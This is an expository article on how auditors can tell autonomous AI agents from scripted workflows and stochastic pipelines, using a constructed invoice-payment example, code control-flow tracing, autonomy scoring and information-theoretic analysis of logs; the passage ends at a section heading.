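# Audit tests for telling autonomous AI agents from scripted workflows

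## Agents, scripted workflows and pipelines with random steps

Vendors sell AI agents, scripted workflows and stochastic pipelines all as "agents". An AI agent chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal and changes them when their consequences change. A scripted workflow follows steps and branches whose order its developers fixed in advance. Many scripted workflows now include a step that calls a language model, whose output varies at random from one run to the next. These workflows are called stochastic pipelines. They are easy to mistake for systems that exercise judgement because they can read messy documents and write fluent messages, and they seldom give exactly the same answer twice.

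Suppose a company asks an auditor to review a product that pays its suppliers' invoices. The brochure calls the product an autonomous accounts-payable agent. The auditor has the brochure, a login, some months of logs and perhaps the source code and a working copy to experiment on. The word "agent" does not establish whether the software decides anything. To find out, the auditor needs a definition that can be tested against code, logs or an experiment. Economists and computer scientists worked on the idea of an agent long before language models existed, and their work provides the basis for such a definition.

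### Agent washing, and why the label matters to an auditor

The software industry calls relabelling ordinary automation as AI agents "agent washing". Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, applied the term to vendors that rebrand chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office tasks) without adding substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. The announcement does not explain how Gartner reached this figure, and the market has changed since June 2025, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale. A few months later, IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent washing* (2025) reported that Gartner considered the practice "commonplace".

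Gartner (2026) warned in May 2026 that many current supply chain planning products do not independently re-sequence objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt their execution logic. This warning is more useful to an auditor because it names missing behaviours that an auditor could check for. IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent* describes the typical mislabelled product as an app with a scripted workflow and some low-level automation, marketed as "agentic". It adds that overstated AI claims can bring trouble with investors and regulators.

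A buyer who pays agent prices for a script loses some money, but the auditor's larger concern is which controls should be in place. Gartner (2026) predicted that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they find only after something goes wrong in production. It blamed uniform rules, because heavy controls on simple tools slow delivery and push staff towards unofficial ones, while light controls on autonomous tools raise operational, security and compliance risk. Gartner recommends four levels of control instead. A tool that only reads data and answers the person who asked needs scoped access, user authentication, usage logs and basic testing. One that drafts or recommends also needs accuracy tests and training for the people who rely on it. If a tool acts only after a human approves each action, the auditor should expect approval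 workflows with an audit trail, strong security testing and an incident procedure. A tool that acts alone needs continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, fast rollback, a named owner, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold.

These levels sort products by what they may do without a human, but don't specify what decides the next step. A plain script that pays invoices overnight belongs at Gartner's top level by permission, even though a patient reader could trace every path it can take. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains why what decides the next step changes the audit. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action from what it has observed. When developers fix a policy at design time, people can inspect and test it before deployment. When the system composes its course of action while running, the particular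 policy does not exist beforehand, so the auditor can examine only the mechanism that generates policies. Code review and good change control therefore cover much of the audit for the script but much less for the agent, where the audit has to rely mainly on monitoring.

### What economists mean by an agent

Economists use the word "agent" in two senses. In the broader one, an agent is anything that chooses, whether a household, a firm or a government bureau. Becker (1976), in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, assumed that choosers maximise something, that markets coordinate their choices, and that their preferences stay stable while prices, time and other scarce resources limit what they can have. Stable preferences make the theory testable, because a change in price must then produce a predictable change in choice, and an analyst cannot excuse a failed prediction by supposing that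 tastes shifted. Becker did not require choosers to be conscious of maximising or able to explain their behaviour, so his approach can be applied to software without settling what a program is aware of.

Becker's approach has a weakness that also matters for auditing. When somebody passes up an apparently profitable opportunity, he assumes a cost that outsiders may not see. He admits that this closes the system in an almost tautological way, and defends it by the predictions that stable preferences still yield. An auditor who assumed unseen costs whenever a product behaved oddly could defend any vendor's claim. Becker also notes that demand can fall when a price rises even if nobody is maximising, so a system's less frequent use of an expensive tool is only weak evidence that it weighs costs against a goal.

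In the narrower sense, an agent works for someone. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. The agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The principal therefore spends money on monitoring, the agent may spend some on guarantees of good conduct, and a residual loss usually remains. The agency cost is the sum of the three. Monitoring, as the paper uses the term, includes budget restrictions and operating rules. If the operating rules are strict enough, the agent has nothing left to decide and is much like a scripted workflow.

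Delegation is difficult mainly because the agent knows things that the principal does not. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, distinguish hidden action, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does, from hidden knowledge, where the agent has private information about its costs or valuation. They argue that without this private information, a contract could control the agent perfectly even if the two parties wanted different things. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this analysis to AI. In one of his examples, a user tells a system to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The system has discretion over everything the instruction leaves out, including whether it may use any platform, which limits are implied, and when it should come back and ask. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, incentives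 and monitoring, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

Discretion is a good criterion for an audit, but private information alone is not. A language model that only copies figures from an invoice into a form is also opaque, even though it has no control over what happens next.

### What computer scientists mean by an agent

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, so they offered two definitions. Their weak notion requires autonomy (the system runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions), social ability (it communicates with other agents or people), reactivity (it perceives its environment and responds in good time) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals). The stronger notion adds that designers conceive or build the system in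 mental terms such as belief and intention. Pro-activeness excludes more ordinary software than the other three criteria do, but it is hard to observe. For example, a program that retries a failed payment after an hour seems to show initiative to anyone who doesn't know that a timer in the code triggers the retry.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to distinguish agents from other programs. They started from a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that every program meets this definition if input counts as perceiving and output as acting. Under their own, narrower definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and acts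 so as to affect what it senses in the future.

Their test case was a payroll program. It takes in hours and rates and outputs payments, so it arguably senses and acts, but its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also lacks continuity, since it runs once and then sits idle until it is called again. The task alone does not decide whether a program is an agent. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might pass.

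The payroll argument is weaker than it looks when applied to modern office software. An invoice program that records each payment in a ledger, then checks the ledger the next morning to avoid paying twice, affects what it later senses even if every step is scripted. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat meets their definition of an agent, and thought the resulting class was too large to be useful without further requirements. Their table of properties lists "flexible", meaning that the actions are not scripted, as optional, but it is the main property an auditor needs to check when investigating agent washing.

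Foster makes that property central, distinguishing a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. He describes a continuum that runs from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and then planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action at runtime. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified state, persists and acts unprompted, but Foster does not count it as an agent because its developers fixed its policy. He offers the continuum as a conceptual decomposition and gives no way to measure where a product falls on it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) comes closer to a checklist. It sets three minimum requirements (a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions)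 and five dimensions for grading the systems that meet them. Statutes, technical standards and the developers of agent software have their own definitions.

All of these definitions rely on the word "goal", but an auditor cannot simply open a program and find its goal. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can take the physical stance and trace the electricity through it, take the design stance and follow its program, or take the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has certain information and goals and working out the most rational move. A human opponent can often manage only the third. For Dennett the choice of stance is pragmatic, and successful prediction does not settle whether the machine really has beliefs. This approach alone would count too many things as agents. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat Yoav Shoham's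 example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. That description adds nothing, because a simpler mechanical account predicts the same behaviour. The useful comparison is therefore between predictions based on an assumed goal and predictions based on the system's flow chart. If assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour better, the assumption is justified, and the size of the advantage gives a measure of goal-directedness.

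### Four properties that an auditor can test

Four properties survive from these definitions once one keeps only what leaves evidence.

An agent chooses its next step. This definition applies Jensen and Meckling's delegated authority and Foster's runtime policy to software. It concerns control flow, which is the order in which a program's steps run and whatever decides that order. Random variation does not count as choice. If a model words an email differently from one run to the next but the same step always follows, the model has chosen only the wording.

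An agent also responds to what it observes. Reactivity and Franklin and Graesser's sensing both require that different observations lead to different actions. A thermostat meets this requirement, so the property alone cannot establish agency. Its absence is stronger evidence against agency, because a system whose actions vary independently of its observations is just noisy.

An agent adapts when the consequences of its actions change, which is different from responding to an input. A program that sends large invoices to a manager and small ones to the bank responds to the amount. If the bank starts rejecting every transfer, the program adapts only if it replaces the policy that no longer works, for example by finding another way to pay. The idea comes from Becker's chooser, whose behaviour shifts when prices shift. Gartner warns buyers about much the same limitation when it describes systems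 that cannot "adapt execution logic".

Lastly, an agent keeps its goal. This property draws on stable preferences in economics and the agenda pursued over time in computer science. Without it, the previous property would be meaningless, because an auditor could call any change of behaviour an adaptation to some new goal. If the goal is fixed, a change of method counts as adaptation only if it still serves that goal.

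The list excludes social ability because many scripts exchange messages. It also excludes beliefs because, on Dennett's account, the predictions are the same whatever one calls the thing being ascribed.

A checkable criterion names the evidence it needs, sets out a procedure that a second auditor could repeat, and fixes a threshold before anyone sees the results. Without these, a criterion such as "operates with a degree of autonomy" would let two competent auditors reach opposite findings on the same product, and neither could show the other to be wrong. To test for adaptation, for example, an auditor might run the product twenty times on a working copy of the payment system and block the usual payment channel each time. Blocking the channel is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system or its environment to see what else changes. The threshold might be that the product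 still pays the right amount by some other route in at least fifteen runs.

The criterion also needs error rates, measured by running the same procedure on systems whose type is already known. The criterion in this example would do badly, because a script whose developers foresaw the fault and built in a backup channel would pass all twenty runs without adapting to anything.

Error rates matter more when true agents are rare. Let *p* be the share of agents among the products that vendors call agents, *s* the share of agents that pass the test, and *f* the share of workflows that wrongly pass it. Among products that pass, the share that really are agents is

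*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 5% of the products advertised as agents are agents and the rest are scripted workflows, and that the test passes 90% of the agents and 10% of the workflows. Out of 100 products, it then passes 4.5 agents and 9.5 workflows on average. Only about a third of the products that pass are agents, even though the test classifies 90% of all products correctly.

### Systems A, B and C

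Three versions of one invoice-payment product make the tests concrete. They are a constructed illustration, and so are all the numbers attached to them.

All three versions use the same language model, set so that the same input can give different outputs. Each starts at seven every weekday morning with the invoices that suppliers have emailed. Each has access to a file of purchase orders, a file of deliveries, a ledger of past payments, and a bank connection with a main channel and a slower backup that costs £5 a payment. Total payments may not exceed £50,000 a day. Some suppliers give a discount for early payment and others charge for lateness, so on a busy day it matters which invoices are paid first. A human clerk works through a queue of cases that the software hands over. The documentation states the same goal for all three versions, which is to pay every valid invoice once, in the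 right amount, by its due date and at the lowest total cost. Each version records a trace, a timestamped sequence of what it observed and did.

The auditor also has to set a system boundary, which defines the components, people and training processes that count as part of the system under test. Here the system includes the language model, any notes it saves, and the orchestration code, which is the ordinary program that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. The system excludes the clerk, the bank, the suppliers, the vendor's developers and the model's training.

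System A is a stochastic pipeline. The model extracts five fields from each invoice: supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and due date. Code does the rest in a fixed order. It checks the ledger for a duplicate, matches the invoice to its purchase order, approves it if the amounts differ by no more than 2%, and pays through the main channel. An invoice that fails any step goes to the clerk. The model receives no information about what happens to the invoices afterwards.

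System B is a routed workflow. The model reads the invoice and the supplier's recent history, then picks one of four labels, each of which starts a script with a single fallback. For an ordinary invoice, the script makes the same checks as System A and pays through the main channel, with the backup channel as its fallback. For an invoice without a purchase order, the script emails the invoice to the head of the department that bought the goods, then sends it to the clerk if there is no answer within two working days. For a credit note, the script sets the credit against the supplier's next open invoice, or requests a refund if there is none. For a dispute, the script requests a corrected invoice from the supplier, then sends the case to the clerk if there is no reply within two working days. Anything else that a script and its fallback cannot finish also goes to the clerk.

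System C is a tool-using loop. The orchestration code gives the model the stated goal, its notes from earlier days and a list of tools. The tools let the model read a document, search any of the three records, email a supplier or a colleague, request the clerk's approval, pay through either channel, postpone a payment, write a note, or declare the day's work finished. The model picks one tool, the code runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again. The code imposes no order on the steps, but it blocks any payment above £10,000 that the clerk has not approved, enforces the daily limit, and stops the loop after 200 calls.

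| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main payment channel returns an error | Code sends the invoice to the clerk | The script tries the backup channel once, then the clerk | The model sees the error and picks the next tool |
| An invoice is 5% above its purchase order | Code sends it to the clerk | If the model picks "dispute", the script emails the supplier; if it picks "ordinary", the check fails and the clerk gets the invoice | The model may search the delivery file, write to someone, ask the clerk or do something else |
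| Invoices exceed the daily limit | Code pays in order of arrival | Code pays the earliest due date first | The model chooses which to pay and which to postpone |
| What carries over to the next day | The ledger and unpaid invoices | The ledger, unpaid invoices and a timer for each open request | The ledger, unpaid invoices and the model's notes |
| What ends the day's run | Code reaches the end of the list | Every script has finished or is waiting on a timer | The model declares the work finished, or the code reaches 200 calls |

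System B is hard to classify. Its model chooses from four options once per invoice, and a script determines everything after that. System C's design allows it to show all four properties but doesn't guarantee that it will. If its model called the same five tools in the same order for every invoice, regardless of the results, System C would behave much like System A but cost more to run.

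## Inspecting the code to see what chooses the next step

An auditor can read the source code to see what can decide the next step, without running the product or risking a real payment. Companies that supply models and tools for building agents have had to explain to their customers how agents differ from workflows. Their definitions suit this test because they mostly concern control flow, which an auditor can trace.

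### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths orchestrate language models and tools, from agents, in which the models direct their own process and choose which tools to use. A chain of model calls, each working on the previous call's output, is a workflow. Routing is also a workflow, because a model or an older kind of classifier sorts an input and code sends it to a specialised follow-up task. Agents are often simple to build, since most are just a model that uses tools in a loop and receives the results.

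OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count an application as an agent if it contains a language model but doesn't use it to control the workflow. Examples include simple chatbots, single-turn models and sentiment classifiers. This exclusion is more useful than the guide's general definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would also cover a script that pays invoices overnight. In an agent, the model must also recognise when the work is complete and pick tools according to the current state of the workflow.

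LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, has the most direct definition. Its *What is an agent?* defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. LangChain concedes that this includes systems in which a model only routes inputs between two paths, which few people would call agents, so it prefers to speak of degrees. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, describes the company's current six levels, which differ in who decides what a step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available.

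| Level | Output of a step | Next step | Available steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| Single model call | Model, for one step | Developers | Developers |
| Chain | Model, for several steps | Developers | Developers |
| Router | Model | Model, when it routes an input | Developers |
| State machine | Model | Model, repeatedly, including whether to continue | Developers |
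| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model, which can build tools and reuse them later |

These definitions conflict over routers. Anthropic counts them as workflows, while LangChain considers them slightly agentic. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is also less clear than it looks, because its workflows include a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and delegates them to other models. The central model's output therefore determines much of what happens next. An auditor who adopted one vendor's terms would inherit these inconsistencies, so it is safer to record what determines each branch before applying a label.

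Another possible criterion is whether the system runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, require such a loop for a system to count as an agent, but they point out that chess engines and rule-based automation have one too. A loop therefore doesn't rule out a script, and a system can make choices without a language model. If a product contains a planner that searches for a good sequence of actions, the auditor should treat the planner's choices like a language model's.

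### Tracing the control flow

The auditor first settles on one version of the code and collects everything that shapes its behaviour, including prompts, tool definitions and configuration files, since a setting can change how a product is classified. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) is a good model for keeping records. It classifies 13 open-source coding agents from their source code, each at a single version, and cites a file and line number for every classification so that readers can check it.

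The auditor next draws the control-flow graph. Each step is a node, whether it is a model call, a tool call, a check in code or a request for human approval, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second step can follow the first. The auditor starts where a run starts and follows the calls outward. Agent frameworks, the ready-made libraries that many developers build on, make this harder by hiding some of the arrows. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can pass its work to another agent with an email tool. The two are connected by a handoff setting in one agent's definition rather than by an ordinary function call in the source, so an auditor who followed only function calls would not see that a web search can lead to an email.

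The auditor then traces the value that each branch tests back to its source and marks the branch as set by code, by a model choosing from a fixed list, or by a model choosing freely. If the value comes from the ledger or the clock, code sets the branch.

Branches that depend on model output need closer inspection. System A's code compares the invoice amount, as read by the model, with the amount on the purchase order. A misread digit can send the invoice down a different path, but the model hasn't chosen that path, because it was told only to report the amount, and the correct amount is the same whatever the code does next. The model chooses only when its output names what should happen next. If every option leads into a sequence that developers wrote, the model is choosing from a fixed list. It is choosing freely if it chooses again after seeing the result, or writes its own commands for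 the system to run, even if developers wrote the list of tools.

The auditor next looks for loops, which in graph terms are groups of steps in which every step can be reached from every other. Most loops, such as those that work through a list of invoices or retry a failed request, are irrelevant here. The relevant kind runs from a model call to a tool and back, and adds the tool's result to what the model reads before its next choice. Without such a loop, a model may write a whole plan at the start but can't respond to anything that happens afterwards.

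Finally, the auditor finds what ends the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches agent code for loops without an effective limit. The program classifies what keeps each loop going as fixed code, the model, a tool, the state of an outside system, an error, or a mixture. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 as faults. In 26 of the 68, stopping depended on the model's output. The paper doesn't count that as a limit, because the model may never produce the required output.

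An endless loop is not a sign of agency. In one confirmed case, the code in a project called LiteRAG repeatedly requests a plan from a model until it can parse the reply. The loop continues because of formatting errors, not because the model decides to carry on. An auditor should record separately whether the model can end the task and whether code imposes a limit. The model's ability to end the task is evidence of choice, while the limit is a safety control that a well-built agent should also have.

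Before opening the code, the auditor also decides how the marks will determine the result. One workable rule is to label the system "fixed" if code sets every branch, "routed" if a model chooses only from fixed lists, and "model-directed" if a model chooses freely anywhere. Beside the label, the auditor notes whether tool outputs return to the model and what ends the run.

### Applying the procedure

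In the constructed invoice example, System A counts as fixed. Each invoice can take one of five paths. It either fails one of four steps and goes to the clerk, or passes all four and the supplier gets paid. The only loop goes through the list of invoices, and the run ends after the last one. On LangChain's ladder, System A is a single model call.

In System B, the model picks a label at one branch, and code decides all the others. An auditor can write out all of the paths, of which there are about a dozen. No tool result returns to the model while the system handles an invoice. The supplier history may include the results of earlier payments, but the model reads it only once, before it picks a label. System B is therefore "routed". How much the model is choosing depends partly on the labels. A clerk could check whether a document is a credit note, so picking that label is close to reading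 a field, but whether to treat a discrepancy as a dispute is more of a judgement.

System C has the smallest graph, with one model call, a set of tools and arrows that return tool results to the model, but it allows far more paths. Counting the three record searches as one tool and the two payment channels as another, the model has seven tools besides the one that ends the day. There are 7 + 7² + 7³ + 7⁴ + 7⁵ = 19,607 ways to order between one and five calls, and the code allows up to 200 calls. Code still sets some branches, such as the block on payments above £10,000 without the clerk's approval, but these only restrict what the model can choose. System C is "model-directed", and a run ends when the model ends it or when it reaches the call limit. It is a state machine on LangChain's ladder, one level below the top, because it can't make new tools.

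If the graph is complete, a "fixed" result is close to conclusive evidence that the model doesn't choose the next step, because no run can contain a choice that the code doesn't allow. A "model-directed" result shows only that the code leaves room for choice.

Products fall into all three classes, even when they are sold under the same description. In nine of Rombaut's 13 coding agents, the model selects the tools and directs the work. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call. Agentless runs a fixed pipeline of ten stages, and AutoCodeRover moves through phases that its code controls. Prometheus is a hybrid in which the model picks tools within each stage and code controls the moves between stages. The classification can also depend on the level examined. Inside a phase, AutoCodeRover's model picks search tools and sees the results, so it would count as model-directed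 under the rule above. The auditor should therefore report the level at which the model chooses freely. Rombaut worked alone and used AI assistants to navigate the code, although he checked their observations against the source.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for building office automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 23% of the workflows were strictly linear, and 19% contained cycles, so a branching diagram is weak evidence that a model chooses the next step. The paper also examined 8,849 assemblies of AI components, 37% of which contained only a chat model, with no tools to choose between. Public templates may be simpler than the systems companies run privately, but they suggest that an auditor will often find a model with little or no control over the workflow around it.

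### Scoring autonomy from code

Two auditors who follow the same procedure may still disagree. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides one useful measurement of how often. It scores applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several model-driven components exchange messages and use tools, on five attributes. Actions and environment describe the impact a system can have, while orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability describe how far people can oversee it. Each attribute has three levels, which raters assign mainly by looking for particular settings in the code.

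Three researchers scored ten applications: the five most popular projects that depend on AutoGen and five chosen for their significance. The table gives the settings, with the number of applications at each level in brackets.

| Attribute and main code flag | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: `code_execution_config` | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools (2) | Runs arbitrary code (8) | 0.30 |
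| Environment: `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Restricted container (1) | Container with wider access (2) | Local machine and internet (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration: `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | One round at most (2) | More than one, with a limit (5) | No limit set (3) | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop: `human_input_mode` | Always asks (2) | Asks about stopping, or mixed (1) | Never asks (7) | 0.65 |
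| Observability: logging and display functions | Display for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

The last column uses Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after allowing for chance. Let *P* be the share of pairs of raters who gave the same level, averaged over the applications. Let *Pₑ* be the share that would match if raters assigned levels at random in the proportions actually used, which is the sum of the squares of those proportions. Then

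κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all the attributes, the raters' kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial.

Raters probably disagreed about actions less than the low kappa suggests. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level, so random scoring would produce many matches. If individual scores followed the same proportions as the final ones, the agreement expected by chance, *Pₑ*, would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for actions and 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 for orchestration. The published kappas would then imply that pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration. The raters did have trouble scoring actions, because developers can add custom tools or a second framework that the AutoGen settings don't reveal. But with only ten applications,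 the gap between 0.30 and 0.67 is weak evidence that actions are much harder to score than orchestration. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right, because nobody compared them with how the applications behave.

These scores measure decision autonomy, the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. Cihon and colleagues explicitly leave "agenticness" aside. The two overlap, but as with Gartner's levels of control, a script can rank above a system whose model chooses the steps. For example, System A ranks above System C because it pays a £20,000 invoice without asking anyone, while System C has to ask the clerk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as something developers can deliberately set without changing a system's capabilities.

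Orchestration comes closest to control flow, and raters agreed on it most. But its main flag, `max_rounds`, shows whether a conversation has a limit, not what decides the order of steps. A scripted exchange with no limit would score as highly autonomous, while System C, with its limit of 200 calls, would score in the middle. The human-input flag can also mislead, because a component that talks to the user may sit on top of many others that run with `human_input_mode` set to never. These flags help an auditor find the relevant lines of code quickly, but the auditor still has to trace the branches.

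### Letting software draw the graph

Drawing the graph by hand takes time, but several tools from 2026 automate parts of the work. Wang and colleagues' AgentFlow recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks and turns them into a graph of agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules. On 60 sample projects, it recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 arrows per project. One older tool recovered a median of 4 nodes and no arrows, and another recovered 2.5 nodes and 2 arrows. Across a larger collection of 5,399 programs, AgentFlow's median analysis took 14 seconds. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a similar extractor for four frameworks, with six checks for structural defects. The newest tool, from *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), looks for security-critical behaviour in agent programs and comes with a test collection of 67 repositories from 11 agent ecosystems.

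All of these tools are designed for security or reliability, and none determines whether a product is an agent. An auditor can use them to produce the graph, and can use the classification of loops by Hou and colleagues to add some of the marks. The auditor has to do the rest, including deciding whether a model's output specifies a next step or only fills in a field.

An auditor could instead ask a language model to read the whole repository, which might be easier. When Hou and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it found 50 of their 68 confirmed faults and ran out of time or hit an error on 75 of 264 projects. They allowed three minutes per project and used GPT-5.5, which newer models have overtaken, so current systems may do better. Repeatability is a more lasting concern. When the researchers ran their own tool three times, the fixed part of the analysis produced the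 same 340 candidate loops each time, but the language model that filtered them kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. An auditor can use a model to find relevant code, as Rombaut did, but should base the result on lines that another person can check.

### Products that inspection misclassifies

Some products have a free loop but always take the same path through it, as System C might. Wang and colleagues explain that their graph shows every route the program permits but not which one a run will take, so only records of actual runs can identify these products.

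A prompt can also contain a script. OpenAI advises developers to turn existing operating procedures into numbered instructions that give a specific action for each step and conditional branches for unusual cases. Suppose System C's prompt told the model to check the ledger, find the purchase order, compare the amounts, pay if they differ by no more than 2%, and otherwise ask the clerk. The orchestration code would still contain a free loop, but the developers would have fixed the order of steps in the prompt. This way of writing automations is spreading. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers 1,248 files from 276 GitHub repositories in which developers describe recurring tasks in formatted text that combines instructions to a model with settings for running it.

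Auditors should therefore read prompts as part of the code and mark their branches too. A prompt that states a goal and some limits leaves the choice of steps to the model, while one that prescribes an action for every foreseeable situation leaves it little choice. But a model may not follow a prompt as reliably as a computer follows code. It may skip a step, or improvise when the instructions don't fit. Auditors should record a product with a prescriptive prompt as "model-directed in code, scripted in prompt", and leave open whether the model chooses its own steps until they test the running system. Similarly, if a developer puts the whole script inside a single tool, such as "process invoice", the model has almost nothing to decide, even though the code gives it a loop and a tool.

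Tools that are added while the system is running cause a different error by leaving the graph incomplete. Some products load tools according to the state of the task or fetch them from outside servers. Wang and colleagues checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged. They found nine missed risks, and tools attached at run time were among the causes. When Hou and colleagues can't resolve a connection, they record it as unresolved instead of guessing where it leads. An auditor should do the same, and shouldn't return a result of "fixed" while any unresolved connection could lead to a model's choice.

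Auditors often can't get the code. Rombaut had to leave out Cursor's AI backend, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Workspace and Claude Code, which Anthropic distributed without published source. A vendor may offer an architecture diagram instead, but that is only the vendor's claim about the code, and it may be shaped by marketing. Even an auditor with full access to the orchestration code can't see how the model chooses, because its weights don't contain readable branches. In these cases the auditor has to work from what the system did, beginning with its logs.

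## Reading the logs to separate response from randomness

Suppose System C's trace shows that it emailed one supplier about a 5% overcharge, then referred an identical overcharge to the clerk the next day. Because the model's output varies at random, the difference could be chance, though a vendor might present it as judgement.

### How much identical runs differ

Language-model systems vary considerably from run to run even when nothing around them changes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which the models called their tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The details they passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, were less similar, at 0.69. That second figure was 0.52 for vague requests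 and 0.72 for clearly specified ones. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking things up in several documents. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. When a model used no more than two sequences on a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more. Question difficulty explains part of this gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four, the relationship between consistency and accuracy disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty.

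Newer models have surpassed those in both studies, so current products may vary less. But the variation seems to reflect uncertainty more than choice, so an auditor who counted it as evidence of agency would tend to rate the most uncertain systems highest.

### Entropy and mutual information

What matters is whether the variation depends on what the system observed. Two quantities from information theory separate this from variation in general. Let *p*(*a*) be the share of the time that a step takes action *a*. The entropy of the action, in bits, is

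*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*).

A step that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0, and one that picks between two actions equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *O*) is the average entropy that remains once the auditor knows the observation *O*. The mutual information is the difference between them:

*I*(*O*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*).

It measures how much easier the action is to predict for someone who knows what the system has just seen.

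The table compares three ways a hypothetical step could pick between the main and backup payment channels when the main channel is equally likely to be working or broken.

| How the step picks | Entropy of the action | Entropy left once the observation is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The fitting channel 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
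| Scripted if-branch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the second row, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47. All three steps are equally varied, but mutual information distinguishes the coin flip from the other two. It also ranks the script above the step that is usually right, so the test filters out noise but not scripts. System B's scripted fallback would score a full bit, while System C would score about half a bit if its model picked the fitting channel 90% of the time.

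A fixed sequence can look highly responsive when the score is calculated from real logs. In System A, the purchase-order match always follows the ledger check, and approval always follows the match. If the auditor treats "the ledger check has just finished" as an observation, it predicts the next action perfectly. Four steps in strict rotation would score 2 bits. The auditor can correct this by comparing actions only at the same step, *S*, which gives the conditional mutual information *I*(*O*; *A* | *S*). For the fixed rotation this is zero. System C has no fixed steps, so the auditor would compare moments that follow the same recent actions.

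Small samples also inflate the score. With *m* kinds of observation, *n* possible actions and *N* records, a system that ignores its observations will still score roughly (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits of mutual information. For ten kinds of observation, System C's eight tools and 200 records, that is about 0.23 bits. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the actions among the records a thousand times and recalculating the score each time. Unless the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the log isn't evidence that the system responds to its observations.

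Even a solid score is only a correlation. Suppose the main channel tends to break on Mondays, and a developer has scheduled a script to use the backup every Monday. The log would show that the script tends to use the backup when the main channel is down, even though it never checks the channel. To rule this out, the auditor has to rerun the system and control its inputs.

### Replaying a run with the inputs held fixed

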